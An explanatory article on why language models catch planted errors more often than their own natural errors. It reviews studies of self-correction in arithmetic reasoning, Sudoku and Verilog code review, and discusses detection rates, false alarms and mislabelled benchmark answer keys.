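# Why language models catch more errors in controlled tests than in real use

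## What an error-detection rate measures

An error-detection rate is the share of the errors in a body of work that a language model notices. People use these models to check text and computer code, often text or code that the model itself wrote. Many published rates come from tests in which researchers deliberately inserted the errors, and a model that does well on such a test may still miss many of the mistakes that arise in ordinary use.

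*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to grade-school word problems and asked them to finish. In some of the solutions, a simple program had changed the result of one calculation to a wrong number, such as 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo, replaced it with 33 and reached the correct answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99 of 100 problems correctly when the text contained a wrong result, compared with 98 when it didn't.

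*Vibe physics*, by the physicist Matthew Schwartz, describes a much longer job. Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a sibling of Sonnet 4.5, through a real calculation in particle physics that ran to 110 drafts of a paper. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and every later result depended on that formula. Claude had stopped reporting mistakes when Schwartz asked it to double-check, but Schwartz found this one and spent hours confirming it. A short instruction pointing to the error was then enough for Claude to derive the missing piece and repair the formula.

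*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of agents (models that work through a task by taking actions, such as running commands), offers a reason to expect this. According to the study, long tasks encourage an agent to commit early to an unstated assumption and reuse it over many steps, which makes the assumption less likely to be challenged later. Still, the physics paper and the word problems differ in length, difficulty, the kind of mistake and who made it. Claude also did find smaller errors in its drafts when Schwartz asked. Finding out which difference matters requires a matched comparison, in which two conditions share the same tasks and differ in only one factor.

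### Detection, location and correction

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three steps that people tend to group under the term "self-correction". Detection means noticing that a piece of work contains an error. Location means identifying the step where the error occurs. Correction means replacing the error with something right. Self-correction is correction by the model that made the error, and researchers call it intrinsic if the model gets no outside information about whether its work is right.

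A model can detect an error without locating it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models judge step-by-step records of agents at work. GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed software-engineering runs as failures, but it named the exact step of the first mistake in only 22% of them. Part of that difference arises because the model chooses between two verdicts but among 23 steps in the typical failed run.

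Language models often correct errors that they fail to detect. Li collected 148 wrong solutions from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and asked the model whether each was correct. It recognised 15 of them as wrong, or 10%. When Li asked it to check and correct the same solutions, it got 43 right, or 29%. The model probably solved the problems again, and a second attempt can succeed even if the model detected no error in the first. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, recognising 82% of its wrong solutions and correcting 27%.

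Final answers alone are therefore a poor measure of detection. In the test by Aravindan and Kejriwal, Mistral Large reworked the false sum to 33 without naming the error, and scored the same as Gemini, which had named it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted false sums in the working that DeepSeek-R1 models write out before they answer. In 55% to 78% of cases on a set of grade-school problems, the working ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models openly corrected the working in fewer than 6% of cases. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the models detecting the error without saying so in the text. They doubt that the models just solved the problem again, because the pattern persisted when the models could not see the question. Either way, a person reading the working would have had no warning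 of the error.

Ryo Kamoi, a researcher at Penn State University, takes the stricter view in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, that a model must detect a mistake before it can correct it, and that detection is the bottleneck. Li's counts show that models sometimes correct a mistake without first detecting it. Kamoi's claim holds better for ordinary work, where a model that solves a problem twice may get two different answers and have no reason to prefer the new one. Kamoi and colleagues also found that many reported successes at self-correction came from tasks whose answers were easy to check.

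### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer scores a hit when it flags a real error and a miss when it overlooks one. A false alarm is a report of an error in correct work. The error-detection rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, so false alarms do not affect it, and a model that flagged everything as wrong would score 100%.

A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, which were common in the software-engineering runs studied by Rahman and colleagues. GPT-5.5 caught 251 of the 306 failed runs, or 82%. But 61% of the runs it flagged had actually failed, which means it also flagged about 161 of the 294 correct runs, more than half. No false-alarm rate can be calculated for GPT-3.5, which also scored 82% in Li's study, because Li asked the detection question only about wrong solutions.

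False alarms do damage when a model acts on them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, five models reviewed and revised their own answers. The revisions improved 233 answers and spoiled 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the main cause was that the model criticized correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models as reviewers of hardware designs, is designed to count both false alarms and missed errors. Its main set contains a correct and a faulty version of each of 114 designs, and the reviewer sees only one version at a time.

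### Where an error comes from and how it reaches the model

A planted error, also called "injected" or "synthetic", is one that a researcher, a program or another model deliberately put into a piece of work. A natural error is one that arose in the ordinary course of work, whoever or whatever made it. A model's own error, often called an "on-policy error", is a natural error made by the same model that has to catch it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors such as a slip in carrying that changed the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252. They compared these with mistakes that a model nearly identical to the tested one had made unprompted. The paper calls those mistakes on-policy, although strictly they are natural errors made by a different model.

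An error can appear to come from someone other than whoever made it. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled with a role. The user role marks what a person typed, the assistant role marks the model's earlier replies, and the tool role marks results from programs the model ran, such as a search or a software test. A researcher can put the same false sentence under any of these labels, so that a planted error looks like the model's own, or the model's own error looks like someone else's. Ordinary users do something similar. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, so the two checkers were reviewing another model's work. The models caught some of each other's mistakes this way, though in a few places all three missed the same terms.

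### Three settings, two of them often confused

Researchers measure detection on planted errors, natural errors in benchmark tasks, and natural errors in deployed use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score the results. The false sums of Aravindan and Kejriwal are planted errors, and the formula in Schwartz's paper is a natural error in deployed use.

The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected fall between these. Agents made the mistakes on their own while repairing software, operating a computer terminal or analysing biological data. But the tasks came from standard benchmarks, with a stated goal and a check on the outcome, and human annotators later marked the first mistake in each run. Rahman and colleagues describe the runs as close to real deployment. This is fair for the software tasks, which began as real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other papers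 go further and call such errors "real-world". For example, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), a test that plants errors partly because natural ones are rare, uses "real-world LLM use" for mistakes in model-written solutions to a mathematics dataset.

From here on, a controlled rate is the share of errors a model catches when researchers chose both the errors and the conditions. A real-world rate is the share of natural errors it catches in ordinary work, with no answer key and no notice that an error is present. Benchmarks of natural errors fall between these two categories, and their rates may resemble either one.

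### The rate as a weighted sum

Any detection rate is an average over different kinds of error, some of them easier to catch than others:

R = Σ (share of error type k) × (chance of catching type k under the test's conditions)

Two error-detection rates can differ because the mix of errors differs, because the conditions change the chance of catching each type of error, or both. These conditions include the role label on the text containing the error, whether the model is asked to look for mistakes, the length of the work, and whether a failing software test reveals the error.

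Suppose there are only two types of error. Slips are local mistakes, such as a wrong sum. Misconceptions are wrong ideas that later work builds on.

| | Slips | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors in the test | 80% | 20% |
| Share of errors in natural work | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a catch, test conditions | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a catch, ordinary conditions | 60% | 10% |

The detection rate in the test is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. With the natural mix and the same catch rates, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%. Ordinary conditions lower the catch rates to 60% and 10%, which reduces the detection rate to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. The change in mix accounts for 30 points of the 53-point gap between the test and ordinary work, and the change in conditions accounts for the other 23.

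The order of these steps changes the split but not the total. Changing the conditions first lowers the rate from 78% to 50%, and then changing the mix lowers it to 25%, so 28 points are assigned to conditions and 25 to the mix. The two orders differ by five points because, in this example, ordinary conditions reduce detection of slips more than detection of misconceptions, so the effect of the conditions depends on how many of the errors are slips. A paper that divides a gap this way needs to specify which change came first.

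There is good evidence that the mix of errors varies. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the failures of model-written code on an artificial benchmark and in real projects. On the benchmark, 72% were assertion errors, meaning that the code ran but gave a result the test did not accept. In the real projects, the prominent errors were instead trying to use a property or function that an object did not have, and using the wrong type of data. The mix also differs between models. In Li's study, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of those of the more accurate DeepSeek model, although the models sorted their own errors and DeepSeek had only 30 to sort. The evidence from deployed use is mostly impressions. In The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, the AI researcher reports that coding models now make subtle conceptual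 errors rather than simple syntax errors, and that they build on wrong assumptions without checking them.

Matching the mix of error types may not be enough, however. Wu and colleagues built a program to plant errors, and with 10,000 tries for each case, it exactly reproduced more than 95% of a model's natural errors. Models they trained on planted errors still recognised natural errors less often than planted ones, usually by a wide margin. Two errors of the same type, even with identical wording, can differ in how they fit the preceding text, but a formula with a handful of types treats them as equal.

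### Why researchers plant errors

The first reason is that errors are scarce. Li gave DeepSeek 500 problems, chosen for their complexity, and got 30 wrong solutions. The model corrected five of those without help, a rate of 17%, but the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% is too wide to be very informative. Phan and colleagues looked for examples in which a model goes wrong and then recovers, and found them even rarer. On one set of competition-style mathematics problems, the four models they tested ended their working with a wrong result in at most 5% of cases.

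Natural errors also come without labels. Phan and colleagues judged it "prohibitively expensive" to mark every step of a model's working as right or wrong, and Kamoi makes the same complaint about human annotation in general. For the agent runs, two people independently searched each record for the first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. Some records were 200 steps long. Even a specialist who suspects an error may need a long time to confirm it, as Schwartz did.

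Planting errors avoids most of this work. The researcher knows where the error is and what the right step would have been, can make as many examples as the test needs, and can show the identical error to every model or to one model under two conditions. But some errors are much easier to plant than others. A short program can introduce an arithmetic error into any worked solution, such as 40 − 7 = 89, which a reader can see is false from that line alone. To plant a mistake like the one in Schwartz's paper, somebody would have to invent a formula that looks natural to an expert and then rewrite everything after it to agree. Planted sets probably contain a larger share of slips because slips take less effort to plant.

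## Planted errors and a model's own errors in reasoning

If planted sets differ from ordinary work only in containing too many slips, planting a better mixture of errors should close the gap. Wu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, came close to testing this. They studied whether small language models could learn self-correction from planted errors, and also measured how often the same models recognised planted and natural errors under the same conditions.

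### Multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues trained language models to multiply four-digit numbers step by step or fill in 4×4 Sudoku grids. They used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each task, they trained a clean copy of each model on correct worked solutions only, and an error-trained copy on a mixture in which one solution in five contained one to four planted errors. After each planted error came the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and then the correct step. The model learned to write the announcement and the correction, but the training skipped the wrong step so that the model would not learn to write it.

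To make the planted errors realistic, the researchers read mistakes that models had made after training on correct solutions, and wrote a program to imitate them. Half the errors it planted in addition problems were wrong carries. The others changed a digit or two, or shifted the result by a small amount. In Sudoku, half the planted errors were illegal moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

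In the test, the error-trained copy continued a solution that had been cut off just after a wrong step. The model had recognised the error if its next line was the announcement, and had corrected the error if the line after that was right. In one condition the program had planted the error, and in the other the clean copy had made it while solving a problem.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
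|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Qwen2.5 kept most of its ability to recognise errors in multiplication but lost much of its ability to fix them. In a quarter of its failed corrections, it repeated the same wrong result. The training raised the accuracy of final answers by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

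In multiplication, a mismatch between planted and natural errors is unlikely to explain why the models missed their own mistakes. The program that planted the errors could exactly reproduce 95.3% of Qwen2.5's natural mistakes, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes and 30% of Gemma's, it produced the same line more than 15% of the time. The models had therefore practised on errors like their natural ones, and often identical to them, yet Gemma still missed four out of five when they arose naturally. The researchers made this check only for multiplication, so a poor match between planted and natural moves could account for some of the much larger drop in Sudoku.

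The position of an error may matter more than its wording. The program chose positions at random, so many planted errors probably landed on steps that the model could do correctly. Natural errors, by contrast, occur at steps that a closely related model got wrong. If the error-trained copy checks such a step by repeating the calculation, it may well get the same wrong number and miss the error. Qwen2.5's tendency to repeat the original mistake fits this explanation. The Sudoku result fits less well, because checking a Sudoku move only requires looking for a clash or for other numbers that the cell could hold, which is easier than finding the move.

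The experiment has several limits besides the size of the models. A model was credited with recognising an error only if it produced a fixed phrase in a fixed place, so flagging the problem three lines later counted as a miss. Wu and colleagues did not penalise a model for announcing a mistake where there was none, as long as its next step was right. That could inflate the recognition rates, but it can't easily explain why they drop on natural errors, since a model that announced mistakes indiscriminately would do so there too. The natural errors also came from the clean copy, not from the error-trained copy being tested. The error-trained copy would have solved some of those problems correctly, so it might do even worse on its own mistakes.

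### Recovery without special training

Half a year earlier, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, or roughly 75 words. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed a number, an operator or a phrase, and the first model carried on as if it had written the altered text itself. Silver and colleagues describe "robust" self-correction in models that had no special training for it. These are the shares of right final answers on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems:

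| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 can fairly be called "robust". The word is generous for Llama and Qwen, which got fewer than half of the problems right after a planted error, and it does not fit the three smallest models.

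These errors were also unusually easy to detect. In most of the examples that Silver and colleagues print, the planted error contradicts a number in the question. For example, a carton of 15 servings becomes a carton of 20, or a tutor's $10 an hour becomes $12. Llama 3.3 70B caught one of these errors by writing that "the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate". A model can find such an error by rereading the question, but that may not be enough if it misread the question in the first place, since the same words misled it before. Silver and colleagues warn that recovery may have been "artificially simple". They suggest planting wrong continuations that the model itself rates as likely, which would make planted errors more like natural ones.

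The term "on-policy" can mislead here, because the tested model wrote only the text leading up to the error, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the error itself. When Llama 3.1 405B also wrote the text before the error, most scores on GSM8K changed by less than five points, although QwQ fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. So for most of these models, recovery from a planted error depended little on which model wrote the text before it.

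Later models recover from such slips more reliably. In the tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal, planted arithmetic errors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 235B by 3% and that of GPT-5.2 by 7%, compared with 35% to 58% for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models had only modest success at telling whether someone had edited their written reasoning, and only after being warned that this might have happened. This is a somewhat different skill from catching errors, since an edit need not be an error.

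### Errors on problems that the model can solve

Tests with planted errors often start from correct solutions, because a researcher who wants a solution with exactly one error needs to begin with one that has none. The easiest source is a problem the model got right. The planted errors therefore appear in problems within the model's ability, whereas natural errors cluster on problems that are hard for it.

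In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors only in solutions that a model had completed correctly, removed the text after the error and let the model continue. On GSM8K, Google's Gemma 2 9B ignored the error and reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases, openly corrected it in 1.6%, and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 40.9% of cases.

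The two sets also used different kinds of planted error, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of task and error. Numerical errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Errors in words, such as a false claim or a reversed conclusion, led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K. Of the variation that these two factors could explain, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% and the kind of error for 0.8%. Whether a case was classified as ignoring the error or openly correcting it depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that sorted the cases, but the share of wrong answers did not depend on this classification.

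This makes a planted error in an easy problem a poor substitute for a natural one. The model can reach the answer without using the faulty line, and a test that scores final answers counts that as recovery. Recovery isn't always higher on easier problems, though. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B kept 70% of its usual accuracy after a planted error on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 45% on the easier GSM8K. An error in the first 100 tokens may do less harm in a long solution, but they did not test this.

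### Natural errors in larger models

The experiments by Phan and colleagues come closest to repeating the Berkeley comparison on larger models. They tested DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which often still gave the right answer after a planted error had corrupted their reasoning. The models rarely recovered from their own errors on the unaltered GSM8K problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning went wrong in 17.5% of problems, and it still gave the right answer in 1.9% of all problems, or about 11% of those where its reasoning failed. The two larger models recovered in 7% and 9% of such cases.

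Phan and colleagues take this to mean that the models have a hidden ability to criticise their work but use it only when someone plants an error. Differences in problem difficulty could produce much the same pattern, because the researchers planted an error in every problem, including the large majority that the models could solve, while the natural failures came from problems the models had failed to solve.

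*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) reduces this difficulty by using only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters attempted each problem eight times, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Its choice matched a manual check in 28 of 30 cases. The resulting set had 2,017 solutions with natural errors, of which only 231 (11%) still reached the right answer.

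Theron also had the models state after every step how confident they were that the work was on track. At the first error, each model's average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models reported almost the same confidence throughout their correct solutions. A model that usually writes "95%" or "100%" could detect a problem internally without changing the number.

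To test repair, Theron also replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. It then reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the stated confidence was 95%. The models could therefore repair some of these errors once the stated confidence was low, which suggests that failure to notice them had been part of the problem. Stating 10% at a correct step lowered the rate of right answers by up to 22.8 points. The experiment had no planted-error condition, so there is no matched rate to compare with the 11% recovery rate, but that rate does show that natural errors can persist on problems a model can solve.

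The reasoning around an error may help it persist. An arithmetic slip planted in a correct solution conflicts with the steps around it, while a natural error usually follows from earlier steps. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that received a message containing another model's answer, along with enough evidence to work out the answer themselves. Wrong messages overturned up to 32% of the answers that a model would otherwise have got right. In 77 of 82 cases examined, the model adopted the specific wrong answer in the message. Changing only a message's stated conclusion had a significant effect in four of nine comparisons, and supporting reasoning made the effect stronger.

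Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect the models from these natural errors, and some models cited the correct evidence but still followed the wrong answer. The errors in this study came from another model, and apparent authorship also affects whether models flag an error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models flag more of their own errors when these appear to be someone else's.

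### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li's error depth hypothesis is another explanation for why natural errors are hard to correct. Under this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem or reasoning badly, while weaker models make more calculation errors, which a second look can fix. Li based it on the seemingly paradoxical finding that DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its wrong solutions.

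The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek made so few errors that its confidence interval contains both of the other models' rates. The difference was larger when Li let the models check and solve again for up to three rounds, with DeepSeek reaching 20%, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 61%. But repeated attempts favour a model whose answers vary, so this result is better evidence about solving again than about noticing errors. Detection does not follow the hypothesis, since DeepSeek recognised 57% of its wrong solutions, a smaller share than GPT-3.5 but a far larger one than Claude. The lack of a false-alarm rate also leaves it unclear how much of GPT-3.5's lead came from a readiness to call any solution wrong.

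Li's classification of errors may also be based on a tiny sample. Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek's errors were misreadings, 33% were faulty logic and 22% were calculation errors. No division of 30 errors gives these percentages, but four, three and two errors out of nine would.

If the percentages are roughly right and apply to all of the errors, GPT-3.5 would have made about 104 calculation errors and 64 of other kinds, and DeepSeek about 7 and 23. The stronger model would then have made fewer deep errors too. Its errors would be "deeper" only in the sense that deep errors were a larger share of the total, because calculation errors fell much more.

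### Selection by survival

The same thing happens when someone checks work more than once. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of the 60 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the 40 hard ones. The first pass catches 54 easy errors and 4 hard ones, a detection rate of 58%.

That leaves 42 errors, of which 36 are hard. A second pass by the same reviewer, at the same probabilities, catches 5.4 of the 6 easy errors and 3.6 of the hard ones, for a total of 9 out of 42, or about 21%. On a third pass the rate is about 11%. The rate falls because most of the remaining errors are ones this reviewer tends to miss, not because the reviewer has become worse.

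In general, if *w* is the share of each kind of error in the original draft and *p* the chance of catching it, the detection rate after *n* earlier passes is

Rₙ = Σ *w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ*p* / Σ *w*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *n* = 0, this is the ordinary weighted average. Each further pass reduces the weight of the kinds of error that are easy to catch. After two passes, 33 errors would remain, compared with about 18 if the reviewer caught 58% of the remaining errors on every pass, as it did on the first.

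A model avoids or fixes some mistakes while it writes, which works somewhat like a first check, and its natural errors are the ones that remain. Planted errors haven't been filtered this way, so the same model can catch, for example, 58% of them and 21% of its own with no change in skill. This example assumes that each error keeps the same chance of being caught. In practice, a new instruction or a different reviewer can change those chances considerably.

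"Hard" in this account means hard for this reviewer, so a hard error can be a simple one. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a program to check the equations in three models' solutions as the models wrote them. Each check took about 25 milliseconds and tested whether the two sides of an equation agreed numerically. If they didn't, the program told the model that the line was wrong but gave no correction. Among the answers with such an error, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three models, about 82% of the gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. The models had been leaving simple algebra errors in place that they were able to fix. The program could not detect a misread question or a poor strategy, so the study doesn't measure how common those were.

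*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studies newer models on harder questions. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in failed solutions that Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote for graduate-level science questions and a set of expert exam questions. Most were slips that did not keep recurring when the researchers gave the model the same step on its own. This is evidence against the idea that a capable model's remaining errors are mainly lasting gaps in its ability. However, repairing one error and letting the model continue raised the share of correct final answers by only 3.8 percentage points on average, partly because the models often ran into further problems later in their solutions to the exam questions.

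### Training on planted errors or on a model's own

The gap between planted and natural errors also affects how developers train models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained a model on a fixed collection of wrong answers with corrections. As training went on, the model corrected more of the wrong answers in that collection and more of the similar ones held back for testing, but its success on answers it had just written itself fell substantially. A developer who looked only at the fixed collection would have missed this decline.

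Their alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to good results. The model therefore practises on its own errors, which change as it does. Wu and colleagues think their results explain why this approach has worked better than planted errors. That is plausible, but they trained no model by reinforcement learning on multiplication or Sudoku, so their experiment is stronger evidence that planted errors work poorly than that reinforcement learning works well.

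Some direct evidence comes from *Learning to Self-Correct through Chain-of-Thought Verification*, which used reinforcement learning to teach a model to check and revise its solutions to 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The training covered only one revision, but the model kept improving with further rounds. Solutions to these puzzles are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to tasks without a clear test of correctness.

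Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to correct itself. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied it to models with weak reasoning in Korean, then gave them 100 incorrect solutions from each of two mathematics sets. The training did not teach them to correct errors in Korean. The researchers concluded that the models first needed to reason better in Korean.

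Training a model on its own errors can also fail if the training signal is poor. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student model wrote solutions to problems it was failing, and a teacher model supplied the preferred next word at each point. After the student made a mistake, the teacher also had to continue from the mistaken text, so its guidance could reinforce the mistake. During training, the student came to match the teacher more closely, but its accuracy on new problems declined.

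## Planted errors and real faults in code and scientific papers

The experiments on reasoning often could not separate the effect of an error's origin from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Code review allows a cleaner comparison because a researcher can use two faulty versions of the same program, one with a bug that a model made while trying to write it and one with a planted bug. The model under test then reviews finished work instead of continuing a half-written solution.

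### Two kinds of bug in the same design

*RTLReviewBench*, from November 2026, makes this comparison for computer hardware. It uses modules of 6 to 134 lines in Verilog, a language for describing the values a circuit stores and how they change with each clock tick. In 97 of the 114 pairs in its main set, the faulty module is a failed attempt by one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand. Twelve models each received a specification and one module, and had to call the module correct or buggy without running it.

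For 42 of the designs with a natural bug, the benchmark also has a mutant, a copy of the correct module with one small change made by a program, such as turning "equal" into "not equal". The twelve models missed 28 natural bugs in 504 verdicts (5.6%) and 9 mutants in another 504 (1.8%). Ten of the models missed fewer mutants than natural bugs. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs. Both conditions used the same specifications and correct modules, so differences in design difficulty cannot explain the gap.

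The benchmark paper suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because its one altered symbol is visible, while a model's bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. A mutation leaves all the other lines unchanged, and those lines still show what the altered symbol should have been. If the mutation flips the condition that resets a counter, for example, the rest of the module still treats the counter as if it reset normally. A model that misunderstood the specification will often have written the rest of the module to match. One module in the main set reset its circuit as soon as the reset signal arrived, although the specification required every change to wait for the clock. Engineers often build circuits that reset immediately, so only the specification shows that this one is wrong. This was the only bug in the main set that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed.

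The study did not test this explanation, and memorization may also contribute. Many of the correct modules come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training, and a one-symbol change to familiar text should stand out. The kind of change also matters. In the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of an if-then choice, close to their miss rate on natural bugs, and none of those that swapped one logical operator for another.

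Research on fuzzing found a similar gap years earlier. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found planted bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones. A likely reason is that the planted bugs lay much closer to the main path that fuzzers explore. Fuzzers don't read code, so a planted bug can be easier for them to find even when it doesn't look odd.

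### Twelve reviewers are not 504 cases

*RTLReviewBench* reports that the difference between 28 and 9 misses is highly significant (*p* < 0.001). The test treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent, but the twelve models all judged the same 42 natural bugs, and a model is more likely to miss a bug that another model missed. Misses clustered strongly in the main set. Excluding Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest at catching bugs, the other eleven models had 29 misses in total, 26 of them on just 22 of the 114 designs. Part of this clustering is built in, because the benchmark singled out those 22 designs because at least half of the models had misjudged them in one version or the other.

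If ρ is the correlation between two models' verdicts on the same bug, the effective number of independent verdicts is roughly

n = 504 / (1 + 11ρ)

The effective number of independent verdicts in each condition is 504 if the verdicts are uncorrelated, about 158 if their correlation is 0.2, and 42 if they are perfectly correlated. The two miss rates differ by 3.8 percentage points. If all 504 verdicts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.2 points, and the difference would be clearly distinguishable from zero. A correlation of only 0.15 raises the standard error to about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval then just reaches zero. This calculation is rough because it ignores that each natural bug shares a design with a mutant.

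Llama 3.3 accounts for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Without it, 19 misses on natural bugs and 5 on mutants remain, so the result does not depend on one weak reviewer. The agreement among ten of the models is also some evidence that these natural bugs are harder than these mutants. It is weaker evidence about other designs, and no single model's difference in accuracy is significant after correction for the number of tests. A better analysis, possible with the published responses, would resample whole designs and keep all twelve verdicts on each design together. Even at face value, the gap is modest, since the models caught 94% of the natural bugs and 98% of the mutants.

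### Faulty answer keys

The main set originally had 120 pairs. A module counted as buggy if it failed its tests in a simulator, a program that imitates the circuit. After the models had finished, an audit found that six of the "buggy" modules did the same job as the correct versions. Three had failed because an explicit time delay put their output slightly behind the clock used in the test. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles the start of a run.

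In 59 of 72 verdicts, the models called these six modules correct, and in substance the models were right. Those verdicts made up half of the 118 apparent misses, and removing the six pairs cut the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Most models had also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, but all of those misses came from the three modules with delays, so removing the pairs eliminated them.

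The answer key also labeled at least one faulty module as correct, and all twelve models rejected it. A table in the module's specification required an output of 1 in a case where the module gave 0, and the tests did not catch the difference. The benchmark kept this module, so 12 of the false alarms it recorded are probably correct rejections.

Mislabeling is a particular risk with natural bugs, because a failed test may be the only evidence that the code is wrong. If the test itself is wrong, a reviewer that correctly accepts the code appears to have missed a bug. Comparing natural and planted bugs without checking the labels can therefore make natural bugs look harder to catch than they are.

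### Rejected correct code and wrong reasons

The twelve models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 verdicts, or 24%, and missed bugs in 59 of 1,368, or 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. When models rejected correct modules, they sometimes misapplied Verilog's rules about the width of numbers and sometimes assumed requirements that were not in the specification, such as requirements about timing or how the circuit should reset.

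A reviewer that calls most modules buggy will miss few bugs of any kind, which can hide a difference between natural and planted bugs. By default, the models had to give a verdict before their reason. When GPT-4.1 instead worked through the code first, its false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini's missed bugs rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. The comparison of mutants and natural bugs used the verdict-first format, in which these two models rejected code most readily, so the gap between the two kinds of bug might be larger in the other format.

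A model that readily rejects code can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. *RTLReviewBench* checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts in the main set. Two models judged each explanation against the correct module and the failed test, and a third settled disagreements. A person reviewed 50 explanations that the models had labelled false and agreed on 48. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Counting only verdicts with those explanations as catches lowers the overall detection rate from 95.7% to 90.2%.

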